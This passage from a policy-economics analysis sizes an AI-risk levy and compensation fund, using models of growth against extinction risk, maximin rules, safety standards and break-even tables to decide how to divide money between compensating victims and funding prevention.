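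Shulman and Thornley's conclusion differs from the corrected version of Jones's mainly because they expect each dollar to reduce the risk by much more. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $400 billion lowers the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure is 22 times as large. They support it by judgement, asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

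The package also provides little information about AI, because at most $10 billion of it goes to AI safety and governance and most of the rest goes to pandemics. Under the analysis's most demanding assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the ten-year probability of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. A fund designer can use this break-even figure without an estimate of the total risk, but must still judge whether a particular safety programme can plausibly achieve that reduction.

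### When AI also brings large benefits

A levy high enough to delay AI would delay its benefits too. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk those benefits could justify. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by g a year and carries an extinction risk of δ a year. In this model, society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g/δ. A year of life in the United States is now worth about 6 years of consumption.

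Suppose growth is 10% a year and the annual risk of extinction is 1%, so the ratio of growth to risk is 10. With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that it reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a relative risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never start.

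A second model gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in return for permanently faster growth.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption would hardly improve the lives of risk-averse people, because they are already rich enough. Longer lives would benefit them much more, since a lower death rate directly offsets extinction risk. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse.

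Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* changes the original model by assuming that the economy would grow 2% a year without AI. Society then has less to gain from accepting the risk of using AI, and in one case the optimal period of use falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also finds that a six-month pause for safety work can raise or lower welfare, depending on risk aversion, the discount rate and how much safer the pause makes AI.

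These benefits should not affect the fund's target, because victims' losses are the same however much other people gain. They do matter in setting a corrective levy, whose rate in the running example ranged from $0.30 billion to $63 billion a year. At the upper end, a designer should estimate how much useful development the levy would prevent.

### Several catastrophes at once

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, evaluates spending as if the rest of the world stayed the same. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show why this can fail when the sums are large. Suppose two catastrophes will each halve future consumption, relative risk aversion is 2, and preventing either one costs 35% of present and future consumption. Society would give up 40% to prevent one while the other still happens, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

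But society would give up only 60% to prevent both. Once it has paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth (0.60 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 33% of what remains. That is less than it costs, so society should prevent exactly one. Governments also can't always start with the worst catastrophe. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing the second and third of three catastrophes is better than preventing all three, even though the first would be the best choice if society could prevent only one.

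A $1 billion levy is about 0.003% of US GDP, so its designer can ignore its effect on the value of other projects. A government considering spending several percent of GDP on AI risk, and similar amounts on pandemics and nuclear war, would have to decide on all three together.

### Maximin

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, a government could follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers this rule for AI and sets out the philosopher John Rawls's conditions for using it. The probabilities must be unknown or nearly so, the chooser must care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes the chooser can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to environmental precautions, adds that the threat must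 be realistic.

AI may meet the first and third conditions, but it meets the second only if people care little about its benefits. Jones's figures for longer lives suggest that many would care a great deal. Sunstein warns that removing the worst case can impose high costs, give up very large benefits and create uncertain new risks. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, and conventional cost-benefit analysis may then support the same decision.

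Maximin can't be used to size a compensation fund if the worst case is extinction, which is equally bad with a fund of $1 billion or $100 billion. Nor does maximin necessarily favour prevention. Lashkari suggests a related rule, under which society judges each action by the least favourable probabilities in a plausible set. If that set includes the possibility that safety research achieves nothing, the worst case with the research is the same as without it, plus the cost of the research. A designer who uses maximin therefore has to justify the worst case assumed for the programme as well as for the hazard.

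### Spending up to a safety standard

A government could instead fix the highest risk it will tolerate and look for the cheapest way to meet that standard. It would then not need to put a price on life or civilisation. In the baseline case of Jones's formula, spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending 2.3 years' GDP would lower it to 0.6%. No amount of spending would lower it below 0.5%, so a stricter standard would require society to develop less dangerous AI or stop developing AI.

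For graded losses, a standard avoids the dispute about ceilings but still depends on the tail index, α. Suppose the law allows trillion-dollar events at most once in 1,000 years. In the running example, the industry already meets this standard if α is 1 or 1.5. If α is 0.6, such events happen about once in 630 years, and the industry has to cut the frequency of events by 37%. The standard gives a fund designer a clear goal for prevention, but lawmakers still have to explain why 1,000 years is the right figure when they don't know what a 10,000-year standard would cost.

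### Testing whether the analysis is stable

Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when costs and benefits have known ranges but no probabilities. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators can adopt it without knowing where in the range the truth lies. The same approach works for a fund:

1. Describe a specific decision, with its cost and the reduction in risk it is expected to bring.
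2. Calculate the benefit for every combination of a low, middle and high tail index, a low and a high ceiling, and a low and a high λ.
3. If the same choice wins in every case, rely on the analysis.
4. If the choice changes, publish the values at which it changes and decide on some other stated ground.

Suppose a safety programme costs $200 million a year and prevents 10% of all events in the running example. The next table shows the programme's yearly benefit. The last two columns include a one-in-a-million chance that an event ends humanity, with that loss valued at λ times yearly world output.

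| α | Ceiling of $1 trillion | Ceiling of $100 trillion | $100 trillion, plus extinction at λ = 100 | $100 trillion, plus extinction at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $29 million | $30 million | $150 million | $1.2 billion |
| 1 | $79 million | $125 million | $245 million | $1.3 billion |
| 0.6 | $381 million | $2.5 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.7 billion |

The programme fails in five of the twelve cases. Without extinction, the decision changes at an α of about 0.74 if the ceiling is $1 trillion and about 0.92 if it is $100 trillion. The α estimated for cyber events was also 0.74, so better data would be unlikely to settle the decision soon.

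Even with fat-tailed damages, cost-benefit analysis is useful for deciding on two other programmes, because its result is the same in every case. If the same 10% reduction cost only $20 million a year, the programme would pass. If the programme cost $200 million but prevented 10% of events below $20 billion and no larger ones, its benefit would be at most $35 million, so it would fail.

The designer should repeat the test with different estimates of the programme's effectiveness and of the probability of extinction. The one-in-a-million assumption implies an annual extinction risk of one in 10 million. If the superforecasters' figure of one in 20,500 is right, extinction costs an expected $585 billion a year at λ = 100, and the $200 million programme pays for itself by reducing that risk by one part in 2,900. The tail index then hardly matters, and the dispute is about whether the programme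 affects extinction risk at all.

When the choice changes, the designer could minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same case. Using only the first two columns, funding the $200 million programme loses at most $171 million a year, if the tail is thin. Refusing it could lose $2.3 billion, so this rule favours the programme. But with the $1 trillion ceiling alone, the largest regrets are almost equal, at $171 million for funding and $181 million for refusing. Minimising regret therefore also depends on the ceiling, though it shows lawmakers what each mistake would cost.

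### Dividing the levy between compensation and prevention

Compensation moves a loss from victims to the fund, whereas prevention removes it. Compensation still raises welfare because, at a relative risk aversion of 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to victims whose consumption has halved. Each dollar the fund pays therefore produces a net gain worth three dollars.

An extra dollar in the fund helps only if an event exceeds the existing balance B, which happens 0.1 × (B/L)^(−α) times a year in the example. Suppose that keeping a dollar in the fund costs developers 5 cents a year more than it earns there. The extra dollar is then worth holding as long as

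3 × 0.1 × (B/L)^(−α) > 0.05,

or (B/L)^α < 6. That gives a balance of $3.3 billion at α = 1.5, $6 billion at α = 1 and about $20 billion at α = 0.6. If victims have lost two-thirds of their consumption, the figures rise to about $6 billion, $16 billion and $102 billion. Neither the ceiling nor λ enters the calculation, but it assumes that victims have no other source of compensation.

The first $3 billion should therefore go to compensation under any of these assumptions, apart from a small amount for prevention programmes that pass in every case. The $20 million programme would take 2% of a $1 billion levy.

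Taking $200 million a year from the levy is a harder decision, because a $20 billion fund would then take 25 years to fill instead of 20. If α is 0.6, the chance of an event above $20 billion before the fund is full rises from 28% to 34%, or to 31% if the programme prevents a tenth of events from the start. Victims would therefore be more exposed while the fund is filling, even if prevention succeeds.

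Lawmakers can avoid that conflict by paying for the larger programme from the separate surcharge on the most capable models. Jones has suggested a tax on AI chips for the same purpose.
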